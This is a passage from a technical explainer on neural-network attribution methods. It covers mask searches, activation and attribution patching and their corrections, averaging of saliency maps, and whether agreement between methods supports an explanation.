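A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel intact, a value of 0 blurs it heavily, and $m \otimes x$ is the partly blurred image. In the paper, the result is called an extremal perturbation.

The search starts with the whole image visible. It runs the network on the masked image and uses a backward pass to calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each mask value. It then adjusts the mask, and repeats these steps for a total of 1,600 iterations. The search recalculates the gradient for each partly blurred image, whereas a saliency map uses only the gradient at the original image.

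The 2019 method keeps the result interpretable by fixing the mask's area and allowing only smooth masks. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi subtracted penalties for large and irregular masks from the score, so the mask depended on how heavily the user weighted each penalty. Fixing the area removes that choice. Masks must be smooth because an unrestricted search tends to find unnatural patterns that exploit quirks of the network.

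Fong and colleagues repeated the search for six mask areas, from 5 to 80 percent of the image, and picked the smallest mask for which the masked image scored at least as high as the original. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15 percent of the image was enough, and blurring the rest raised the score. Six searches take 9,600 pairs of forward and backward passes, which is less computation than occluding a 224 by 224 image one pixel at a time. Occluding single pixels also doesn't test combinations of pixels.

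Running the network on the image with the final mask applied shows whether the visible region is sufficient. Fong and colleagues also claim that any smaller mask must score lower, which is harder to establish. A gradient search can stop at a good mask and miss a better one, and testing six mask areas leaves large gaps between sizes. It is safer to call the result a small sufficient region than the smallest one.

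A sufficient region can also leave out redundant evidence. With two redundant smoke detectors, keeping either one preserves the alarm, so the mask may reveal only one. Fong and colleagues describe a second version of the search that looks for the region whose removal lowers the score most, which would have to remove both detectors.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a perturbation test for a model's components. For example, a language model should complete the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". We run the model on this prompt and on a contrasting one with "Beijing" in place of "Barcelona", and store the activations from both runs. Then we run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from the Beijing prompt. If the model becomes much less confident in "Spain", that component carried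 information the answer depended on.

Let $a$ be the component's original activation, $a + \delta$ its value on the contrasting prompt and $M$ the score, for example the log-probability of "Spain". The effect is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

The contrasting prompt serves as the baseline, so it determines what the test can find. A head that detects a request for a country has similar activations on both prompts, so patching it would change little, even if the model couldn't answer without that head.

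Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Testing each one would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It approximates $M$ near the original activation by a straight line, the first-order Taylor expansion:

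$$M(a + \delta) \approx M(a) + \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

Subtracting $M(a)$ from both sides gives the estimate

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

This is gradient times input applied to a component, with the contrasting activation as the baseline. The two forward passes give $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

The estimate is exact if the score follows a straight line between the two activations. Suppose instead that it rises steeply and then levels off:

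$$M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$$

If the patch raises the activation from 0 to 3, the slope at the start is 1, so attribution patching predicts that the score will rise by 3, but it rises by only 0.95. If the patch lowers the activation from 3 to 0, the slope at the start is only 0.05, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.15, but the score falls by 0.95.

Underestimating a component's effect is a more serious error than overestimating it when researchers use the estimates to choose what to test. An exact patch will expose an overestimate, but a component with an estimate near zero may never be patched.

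### What researchers found in 2023 and 2024

Attribution patching helped find important parts of a model even though its individual estimates were poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to score the connections between components and kept those with the largest estimates. They compared these connections with circuits, which are sets of connected components that earlier researchers had identified by hand as responsible for a task. On two of three tasks, their method recovered the circuits better than a slower search that tests connections with activation patching.

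On a small model that completes Python documentation, however, the estimates explained little of the variation in the measured effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which mostly reflects this scatter. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that estimates and measurements were spread about equally widely. The slope therefore doesn't support Syed and colleagues' general conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

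Some of the outliers were real overestimates. When Syed and colleagues moved the activation of one such connection gradually towards its contrasting value, the score levelled off, as in the example above. They also found that running the slower search on the connections attribution patching had kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

Attribution patching fails if the score measures the distance between the model's output and its own unpatched output. That distance starts at its minimum of zero, where every gradient is also zero, so the method estimates that no component has any effect.

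In 2024, Kramár and colleagues studied the underestimates in Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and identified two common causes. The first is saturated attention. An attention head uses a softmax to set the weight on each earlier token, and the softmax is almost flat when one token receives nearly all the weight. If the weight follows a logistic curve and a patch lowers that token's input to the softmax from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the slope at 6 predicts a fall of only 0.015.

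Their repair calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$\hat\Delta = (w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{original}}) \cdot \nabla_w M$$

Here, $w$ stands for the attention weights. The extra work for all heads together costs less than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but attribution patching estimates 0 if it puts the indirect effect at −1. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculate the estimates and average their absolute values. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, which keeps the average above 0. This method takes an extra backward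 pass for each layer. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a clear effect on another.

Kramár and colleagues call the repaired method AtP\*. They recommend testing components with activation patching, starting with those that have the largest estimated effects, which reveals any overestimates. To look for underestimates, they patch random groups of the untested components. If groups that include a component have about the same average effect as groups without it, its effect is probably small. This comparison gives an upper limit on the effects they may have missed, if the effects of the components in a group roughly add up.

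### A second-order correction

A Taylor expansion has further terms, and the next one measures curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add it to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The full matrix would be enormous, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. Differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives this product and takes one more backward pass.

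The correction can overshoot if the patch is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculate the gradient and the curvature at each one. The upper limit on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. For the score that levels off, the results are:

| Change in activation | Exact effect | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
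|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| From 0 to 3 | 0.95 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 0.88 |
| From 3 to 0 | −0.95 | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.90 |

One step removes most of the error for the small patch, but it makes the estimate worse for the rise from 0 to 3 and gives it the wrong sign.

The same thing happened in a real model. Zhang and Wang compared the methods on 14 combinations of model and task, and one step reduced the error in 13 of them. The exception was Pythia-410M on indirect-object identification, a task in which the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". The table shows five of the 14 cases. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

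| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction can change which components look important. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task but ranked 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

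On factual completion, most of the error remained after five steps, which is puzzling if curvature is the cause. Integrated gradients along the same path should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, because the method is complete. But on Gemma-2-2B, ten points left an error of 40.57 percent, almost the same as five steps of the correction (40.66 percent). The path may contain a sharp jump that both methods stepped over, or the reference measurements may differ from the gradient calculations in some other way, but Zhang and Wang's comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

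Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only those components for which the curvature term is large relative to the first-order estimate. They use this ratio as a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

On Pythia-410M, a score cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of the components and caught 89 percent of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But the score's numerator is twice the absolute value of the one-step correction, so anyone who has calculated the score already has that correction. The score can therefore save work only if a step that needs more compute follows, such as a five-step correction.

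A broader problem with this approach is the compute it requires. Each component needs its own curvature term, which takes one forward and two backward passes, whereas activation patching gives the component's exact effect in one forward pass. The correction is therefore useful for understanding why attribution patching fails, but it is hard to justify as a way to save compute.

### Correcting many estimates with a few exact measurements

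An exact measurement reveals a component's true effect and also the error of its estimate. If other components have similar errors, that one measurement can help correct them too. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, built the method GUIDED-AP on this idea. For a single prompt and one layer of the model, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer with attribution patching.
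2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each. Measure these 64 neurons exactly with activation patching.
3. Subtract each estimate from the exact effect to get its error, and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Spend another 192 exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the sample.
5. Add the median error to the estimates of all neurons that remain unmeasured.

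Suppose three sampled neurons have estimates of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20 and exact effects of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.30. The errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. Adding the median error, 0.03, to an unmeasured neuron's estimate of 0.05 gives a corrected value of 0.08. The one large error raises the mean error to 0.05. The median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tried.

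Most of the unmeasured neurons have small estimates, so the sample has to include neurons with small estimates too. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the overall error in eight of the nine combinations.

Each measurement used on the sample leaves one fewer for the neurons with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method helps if the common shift removes more error than the lost measurements would have. This requires most of the errors to have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from 2024, at least three-quarters of the errors had the same sign in about half of the cases.

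Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDED-AP on three layers of this model, each with 14,336 neurons, using 100 prompts for each of three tasks. The comparison method used the same computing time to measure exactly the neurons with the largest estimates, and left the other estimates unchanged. GUIDED-AP's average error was lower by 17 percent on indirect objects, 26 percent on factual completion and 20 percent on subject-verb agreement. When they recalculated the final scores with higher numerical precision, the reductions were between 10 and 23 percent.

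A smaller comparison on the same model, with 30 prompts per task, included several other methods. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total true effect, followed by the seconds per layer:

| Method | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% (0.3 s) | 1.83% (0.3 s) | 1.40% (0.3 s) |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% (2.6 s) | 1.73% (1.3 s) | 0.91% (1.7 s) |
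| AtP\*, then exact measurement | 1.29% (3.5 s) | 1.72% (2.7 s) | 0.90% (2.6 s) |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% (18.7 s) | 1.76% (18.7 s) | 1.03% (18.8 s) |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% (2.7 s) | 1.23% (1.3 s) | 0.72% (1.6 s) |
| Exact measurement of all neurons | 0% (125 s) | 0% (53 s) | 0% (69 s) |

The measurements confirm that the curvature correction isn't worth using here, because it took several times as long as exactly measuring the effects with the largest estimates and left more error. AtP\* barely helped, which fits Kramár and colleagues' advice to use plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over prompts.

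The gain of 17 to 26 percent is small in absolute terms, because plain attribution patching was already within 2 percent of the truth by this measure. Both GUIDED-AP and its main competitor also found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. GUIDED-AP mainly improves the many small estimates, which matters for someone who wants accurate values for a whole layer, but much less for someone who only needs a shortlist.

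Whether GUIDED-AP saves time also depends on the accuracy required. For an average error of 1 percent on indirect objects, measuring the largest estimates took 7.9 times as long as GUIDED-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact measurements reached 1 percent in about a third of the time GUIDED-AP needed. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP did not reach 1 percent.

### Correcting average effects over many prompts

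Researchers often want a component's average effect on a task instead of its effect on one prompt. GUIDED-AP has a second version for this purpose, which relies on attribution patching's tendency to misjudge the same component in the same way on many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each attention head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, where they made no exact measurements.

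On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75 to 79 percent for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The reduction is much larger than the 17 to 26 percent for single prompts, partly because the baseline here is uncorrected attribution patching, which is easier to beat than a method that spends the same time on exact measurements.

On the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B, the correction instead increased the error by 52 percent. A correction reduces a head's average error only if it has the same sign as that error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 reduces it to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 raises it to 0.15. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head on the prompts where its estimate was largest, and the errors there may not have been typical. On subject-verb agreement, they found no clear improvement.

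Zhang and colleagues also project that, in the cases where the correction helped, a study would need between about 500 and 2,700 prompts before the correction justified the measurements it requires. For 100 prompts, exactly measuring the effects with the largest estimates did better in every case.

Even so, the 1,600 measurements were much more useful for estimating the gradient's errors than for estimating the effects directly. When the researchers averaged the measured effects for each head and ignored the gradient, the error was 6 to 15 times as high as with the correction. A head's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so a few measurements don't capture its average well. The gradient estimate follows some of that variation, so its error is more stable and easier to learn.

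### A robot model in which the estimates failed

All of these methods assume that the gradient at least roughly predicts the effect of an intervention. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, using two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both generate a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers changed the instructions by using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that were not in the scene, or deleting the text.

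They then patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the part that generates movements, and measured how far the prediction was from a recorded demonstration. After running attribution patching on every layer, they checked a selection of layers with activation patching:

| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

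The estimates predicted the measured effects very well for GR00T N1.7 but were almost unrelated to them for π0.5. The published p-values imply roughly 60 comparisons for π0.5, so we can't rule out a weak correlation, but a correlation above about 0.35 is unlikely.

Reversed directions caused the most striking errors. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while activation patching found a strongly negative one. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation to 0.25 but left the Pearson correlation at 0.097, so they accounted for only part of the disagreement between the two methods. Attribution patching also underestimated the size of the effect in most layers.

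The cause is unclear. Kramár and colleagues cautioned that attribution patching may be less accurate for whole layers than for small components, because curvature matters more when changes are larger. But Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole layers in both models, and the estimates failed in only one. The choice of score may also have contributed. A squared distance from the demonstration has a gradient near zero whenever the prediction is already close, which is similar to the problem Syed and colleagues described. Wulff and Cangelosi didn't test this explanation.

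Testing the largest estimates first would have been a poor way to find these layers, since their estimates were near zero. A random sample of exact measurements, like the one in GUIDED-AP, would give a fairer check. If the sampled estimates don't correlate with the measured effects, the researcher knows not to use the gradients to choose further tests.

### Why single effects don't show how components work together

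Even perfect estimates of single effects say little about what happens when several components change at once. For two components with changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the effect of patching both is approximately

$$\Delta_{12} \approx \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \delta_1^\top H_{12}\,\delta_2$$

The last term measures how the slope for one component depends on the other. If the score is the product of two activations and both rise from 0 to 1, the whole effect comes from this term. Redundant components cause the same difficulty.

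Zhang and Wang's correction leaves out these cross terms. Including them would take a lot of computation, since the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B form 662,976 pairs, and larger groups add further terms. Zhang and colleagues likewise say of GUIDED-AP that accurate effects for individual components don't show that a circuit built from them is faithful to the model. Kramár and colleagues' check with random groups relies on effects roughly adding up, so it can miss a component that matters only in combination with another.

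A mask search can test combinations directly. Fong and colleagues applied theirs to a layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, and looked for a small set of its 528 feature maps that would preserve the score. In one example, 25 were enough. The network had run with only those 25 maps, so the result applies to the set as a whole. Similarly, researchers who claim that a circuit of heads in a language model produces a behaviour have to intervene on the whole group.

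## Does averaging several explanations give a better one?

The squared error of an average of several attributions is never larger than their average squared error, but it can be larger than that of the best one. In tests on image classifiers, plain averages beat every individual method in some comparisons and lost to the best one in others. Researchers got more consistent gains when they weighted the methods to fit the results of perturbation tests on the model. But no weighted average can give a high score to a feature that every method scores at zero.

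### From several attributions to one

Before we can merge attributions, we have to put their scores on a common scale. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, merged seven kinds of map for an image classifier. Without rescaling, one method with very large scores, PolyCAM, drowned out the rest. They compared four ways to rescale an attribution $a$:

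| Scaling | New score of feature $i$ |
|---|---|
| Min-max | $(a_i - \min a)/(\max a - \min a)$ |
| Z-score | $(a_i - \text{mean of } a)/(\text{standard deviation of } a)$ |
| L1 | $a_i / \sum_k \lvert a_k\rvert$ |
| L2 | $a_i / \sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}$ |

The choice of scaling can change what the scores seem to mean. Min-max scaling turns (−5, 0, 5) into (0, 0.5, 1), so the strongest evidence against a class gets 0 and an irrelevant feature gets 0.5. *NormEnsembleXAI* (2024) compared combinations of scaling and merging rules on two image datasets. Robust scaling, which uses the median and interquartile range, produced the least robust merged maps.

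We also have to decide whether to keep the signs. In the earlier loan example, debt had the second-largest score in both explanations, −0.30 in one and +0.25 in the other. Averaging the signed scores gives debt −0.025 and puts it last. If we average the absolute values instead, debt gets 0.275 and ties for first with income and savings. Signed averages make a feature look irrelevant when the explanations disagree about its sign, while absolute values no longer show whether a feature counted for or against the loan.

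The remaining steps are to choose a weight $w_j$ for each method and add up the weighted scores:

$$\bar a = \sum_j w_j\, a_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here, $a_j$ is the rescaled attribution from method $j$. *MESD* (2026), a measure of how fairly explanations treat different groups, combines attributions from methods such as SHAP and LIME in this way. It uses L1 scaling and keeps the signs, and users can set the weights by hand or optimise them.

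### Why an average beats the typical method

Suppose a true attribution $t$ exists, and let a method's error be the sum of its squared differences from $t$. We can split each method's difference from the truth into its difference from the average and the average's difference from the truth:

$$a_j - t = (a_j - \bar a) + (\bar a - t)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$\|a_j - t\|^2 = \|a_j - \bar a\|^2 + \|\bar a - t\|^2 + 2\,(a_j - \bar a)\cdot(\bar a - t)$$

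Now take the weighted sum over all methods. The last term disappears, because the weighted differences from the average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

$$\|\bar a - t\|^2 = \sum_j w_j\|a_j - t\|^2 - \sum_j w_j\|a_j - \bar a\|^2$$

When several explanations are averaged with equal weights, the error of the result equals the average error of the individual methods minus their spread around the result. Rieger and Hansen (2019) derived this identity in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. The spread can't be negative, so the error of the averaged explanation is never larger than the average error of the methods.

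Two cases with true scores of (1, 0) and equal weights show how much the gain can vary:

| | Errors that partly cancel | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | (0.8, 0.4), error 0.20 | (0.6, 0.4), error 0.32 |
| Method B | (1.0, −0.2), error 0.04 | (0.4, 0.6), error 0.72 |
| Average error | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Merged attribution | (0.9, 0.1), error 0.02 | (0.5, 0.5), error 0.50 |

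In the left column, A scores the second feature too high and B scores it too low, so the averaged attribution is more accurate than either. In the right column, both methods score the first feature too low and the second too high. Averaging barely reduces this shared bias, and the result is less accurate than A alone.

For two methods with equal weights, the average beats the better one only if

$$\|e_2\|^2 + 2\,e_1\cdot e_2 < 3\,\|e_1\|^2$$

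where $e_1 = a_1 - t$ is the difference from the truth for the better method and $e_2$ is that for the weaker one. If the differences are unrelated, the middle term is zero, and the weaker method's error must be less than three times the better one's. Shared bias makes the condition stricter. Opposite errors relax it, which is why averaging helped in the left column even though A's error was five times B's.

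The identity holds for any list of scores we substitute for $t$, including a wrong one. It is a fact about averages, not neural networks, so we can't use it to determine what the true attribution is or whether there is only one. Rieger and Hansen assumed that a true attribution exists.

### Plain averages on image classifiers

Rieger and Hansen had no known correct explanation to compare merged maps against, so they tested them indirectly. They averaged the maps from five gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass. They divided each ImageNet photograph into about 300 segments. As in Brunke and colleagues' comparison of RISE and Grad-CAM, a map scored well if replacing its highest-ranked parts with a baseline quickly lowered the classifier's output.

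They also tried AGG-Var, which divides each feature's average score by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, to lower the rank of disputed features. The results on five networks were:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
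| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The plain average beat the best single method by up to 3.3 points. The paper claims a win on every network, but on ResNet-50 the average only tied. The best single method varied between networks, so an average is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which method suits a network. AGG-Var made little difference, probably because its constant was ten times the average standard deviation. It therefore divided a feature with no disagreement by 10 units and one with average disagreement by 11. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the averages did about as well as the best single methods.

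Averaging may also make explanations harder to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen altered 100 images almost invisibly so that their explanations would resemble those of other images. The attacks raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, but by only 0.54 for an average of three methods. The attacks on the average also changed the images less, which Rieger and Hansen consider further evidence of robustness, but it may mean that a stronger attack would have succeeded. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which averages explanations of three different types of model, the merged explanation was about as robust as the three were on average, and so less robust than the best of them.

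Mahlau and Nolde averaged seven methods, including the perturbation methods RISE and iGOS++, which searches for an informative mask. They tested the average on 2,000 images per dataset. A map does well on the insertion test if the class probability rises quickly as pixels are added to a baseline image in the order of their scores. The deletion test works like Rieger and Hansen's, but with pixels instead of segments. On ImageNet, the average did better than all seven methods on insertion but worse than three of them on deletion.

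The best of Mahlau and Nolde's ten merging rules took the average across methods and subtracted half the standard deviation. This raised the insertion score from 0.381 to 0.390 on ImageNet and from 0.674 to 0.680 on photographs of traffic signs. Most of the more elaborate rules did worse than the plain average. When Mahlau and Nolde started with the best method and added the others in order of quality, the fourth, fifth and seventh each lowered the insertion score. The deletion score was best when they merged only the top two methods.

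### Using perturbation tests to choose the weights

Equal weights treat a poor map and a good one alike. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead choose new weights for every prediction. They blur a random region $R$ covering a fifth of the image and compare the drop in the model's output with the total score of the pixels in that region. The average squared difference is called infidelity:

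$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in R} a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x \text{ with } R \text{ blurred})\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The method picks the weights that minimise infidelity. Perturbation tests thus determine how much each saliency map contributes, which makes this a more direct combination of the two families than an average of their scores. Decker and colleagues used 50 random regions to choose the weights and 200 new ones to evaluate the result. Lower values are better:

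| Network | Best of seven single methods | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT (a transformer) | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin (a transformer) | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average never beat the best single method. An average with optimised weights had 7 to 13 percent lower infidelity than that method, and choosing the weights took about one second per image. The best weights varied widely between images, so no fixed set would have worked as well.

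The "provably better" claim is based on being able to reproduce any single method by giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. The best possible weights therefore can't do worse than the best single method. In the earlier example with shared bias, the best weighting would use A alone, with its error of 0.32. In the example where errors cancel, weights of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B would reduce the error to 0.004.

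In practice, we can only estimate the best weights from a limited number of perturbation tests. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, weights estimated from $m$ tests of $k$ methods fall short of the best possible infidelity by no more than

$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

The constant $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that any of the methods can make in a single test. For seven methods, 50 tests and 95 percent confidence, the limit is at least 3.9 times that largest error, so it guarantees nothing. It can't fall below the largest error until the number of tests, $m$, reaches about 770. Only the experiments provide evidence that 50 tests are enough.

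The guarantee also applies only to the measure we optimise. Decker and colleagues ran another test of faithfulness on ResNet-18, which removes the 10 percent of pixels with the highest scores. The output fell by 2.66 for weights optimised for infidelity, but by 3.09 for guided backpropagation alone. Weights optimised for robustness, meaning stable scores under small changes to the image, did best, with a fall of 3.36. But on several other networks, those weights gave a higher infidelity than the best single method. Robustness alone is a poor goal because a map that is the same for every image is perfectly robust but gives no information about the prediction.

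*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats infidelity as one of many possible definitions of faithfulness. The definitions differ in which inputs they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the assessments. Some changes to the definition matter little. For example, when Decker and colleagues replaced blurring with zeros or the image's mean value, their weights still gave the lowest infidelity among the methods tested.

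Another experiment merged scores from both families. On 100 images with ResNet-18, three gradient methods together reached an infidelity of 2.82, where lower is better. Three perturbation tests reached 2.92, and all six methods reached 2.76. The mixture was only 2 percent better than the gradient methods, although it combined twice as many methods. In a separate test with 100 images on the same network, a different set of three gradient methods reached 2.46. If the images were comparable, the choice of methods mattered more than including both families.

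### A consensus method for tables

Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, present a weighted average for tabular data. WISCA merges LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and three other methods into one list of scores for the whole model, so it doesn't explain single predictions. It first applies min-max scaling. For classifiers, it then multiplies the attribution for each prediction by a weight that depends on the predicted probability $p$:

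$$\pi(p) = 1 - 4p(1-p)$$

The weight is 0 at $p = 0.5$, 0.64 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99, so confident predictions count most. This makes sense with two classes. With six classes, a probability of 0.5 is far above the 1/6 expected from a random guess, but it gets a weight of 0, while 1/6 gets 0.44.

To validate WISCA, the researchers created six datasets in which a known formula calculates the outcome from three or four columns, and the other columns are irrelevant. They trained six types of model on each dataset and checked whether the columns in the formula ranked highest. WISCA ranked them first in four of the six datasets. The main alternatives, the plain average and a vote among the methods, came close in several cases. The geometric and harmonic means did badly, as expected, because neither can handle zero or negative scores properly.

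These results don't establish that WISCA beats the best single method. Banegas-Luna and colleagues report that WISCA's rankings correlated most strongly with those of the methods that did best on the same test, usually random forest importance or permutation importance. It is useful to match the best method without knowing in advance which one it is, but some correlation is inevitable because WISCA includes those methods' scores.

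The test also measures whether WISCA finds the formula, which the model may not use. Random forest importance can be computed only for forests, so for a neural network it presumably came from a separate forest trained on the same data. That forest could identify the columns in the formula even if the network relied on others.

Banegas-Luna and colleagues also applied WISCA to three real datasets, where they could only judge whether the results looked plausible. For three of the six models that predict cervical cancer risk, the record's identification number was one of the highest-scoring features. The researchers say that this number can't be the only explanation of a model. But a model may still have relied on it, and a perturbation test could have checked whether it did. The researchers acknowledge that explanations of real data need human validation.

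### What an average loses

A feature that only one method detects loses most of its score in an average. If one of five methods gives a feature 1 and the others give it 0, its average is 0.2, below that of a feature that all five score at 0.3. Rules that penalise disagreement lower the score further. Mahlau and Nolde's best rule subtracts half the standard deviation of the scores from their average. The standard deviation here is 0.4, so the feature's score falls to 0. This helps if the one high score is an error, but does harm if the other four methods miss the feature because they share a flaw.

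If the weights are non-negative, a feature's average score lies between the lowest and highest scores the methods gave it. If they all miss a feature, the average misses it too. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods carries over, and they recommend choosing a diverse set. However, an average can rank a feature first even if no method did. If two methods give three features the scores (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.9, 0.5), so the middle feature, which both methods had already scored highly, ranks first.

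Averaging also removes differences between methods that can help explain how a feature works, such as a high gradient with a low occlusion score near a threshold. In the phone bill example, the gradient is (1, 10) for the basic charge and usage, while occlusion gives (1, 0.1). After L1 scaling, these become (0.09, 0.91) and (0.91, 0.09), and their average is (0.5, 0.5). This gives the two inputs equal importance, which is wrong both for the price of another unit and for how much each input contributes to this month's bill.

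*Meta-Explainers* groups and evaluates explanations before merging them, which is meant to preserve the strengths of each technique. Averaging is easiest to justify when the explanations estimate the same true attribution and differ only by sampling noise, as with several KernelSHAP runs that use the same baseline but different random masks.

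## Is agreement between methods evidence that an explanation is right?

Agreement between two methods supports an explanation if both measure the same thing and are unlikely to make the same mistake. Many methods share gradients, baselines or masked inputs, so they often make the same mistakes. Two saliency maps can also look alike because both reflect the input image rather than what the network learned. Low agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since different feature rankings can be equally faithful to the network.

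### The case for agreement

Schuster and Boge (2025) draw on the philosophy of science in *How can we trust opaque systems?* to argue that agreement between methods is evidence that an explanation is right. If several methods with different sources of error give the same result, an error in one of them is unlikely to explain the agreement. They cite the population biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". The argument is attractive for neural networks because we rarely have a correct explanation to check the methods against.

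All the methods could still give the same wrong explanation, so Schuster and Boge set two criteria. Explanatory robustness (ER) requires different methods to give consistent explanations, and explanation method robustness (EMR) requires each method to be consistent by itself. Each criterion has one condition about similarity and one about difference.

Let $z$ be an input together with the model's output, $X(z)$ one method's explanation of it and $\hat X(z)$ another method's. The distance between two explanations is $d$, the distance between two input-output pairs is $d'$, and $\phi$ converts the second method's explanation into the format of the first. The other Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the application:

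| Condition | Formal version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ER-1 | $d(X(z), \phi(\hat X(z))) < \varepsilon$ | Two methods explain the same case alike |
| ER-2 | $d'(z_1, z_2) > \gamma \Rightarrow d(X(z_1), \phi(\hat X(z_2))) > \epsilon$ | Two methods explain different cases differently |
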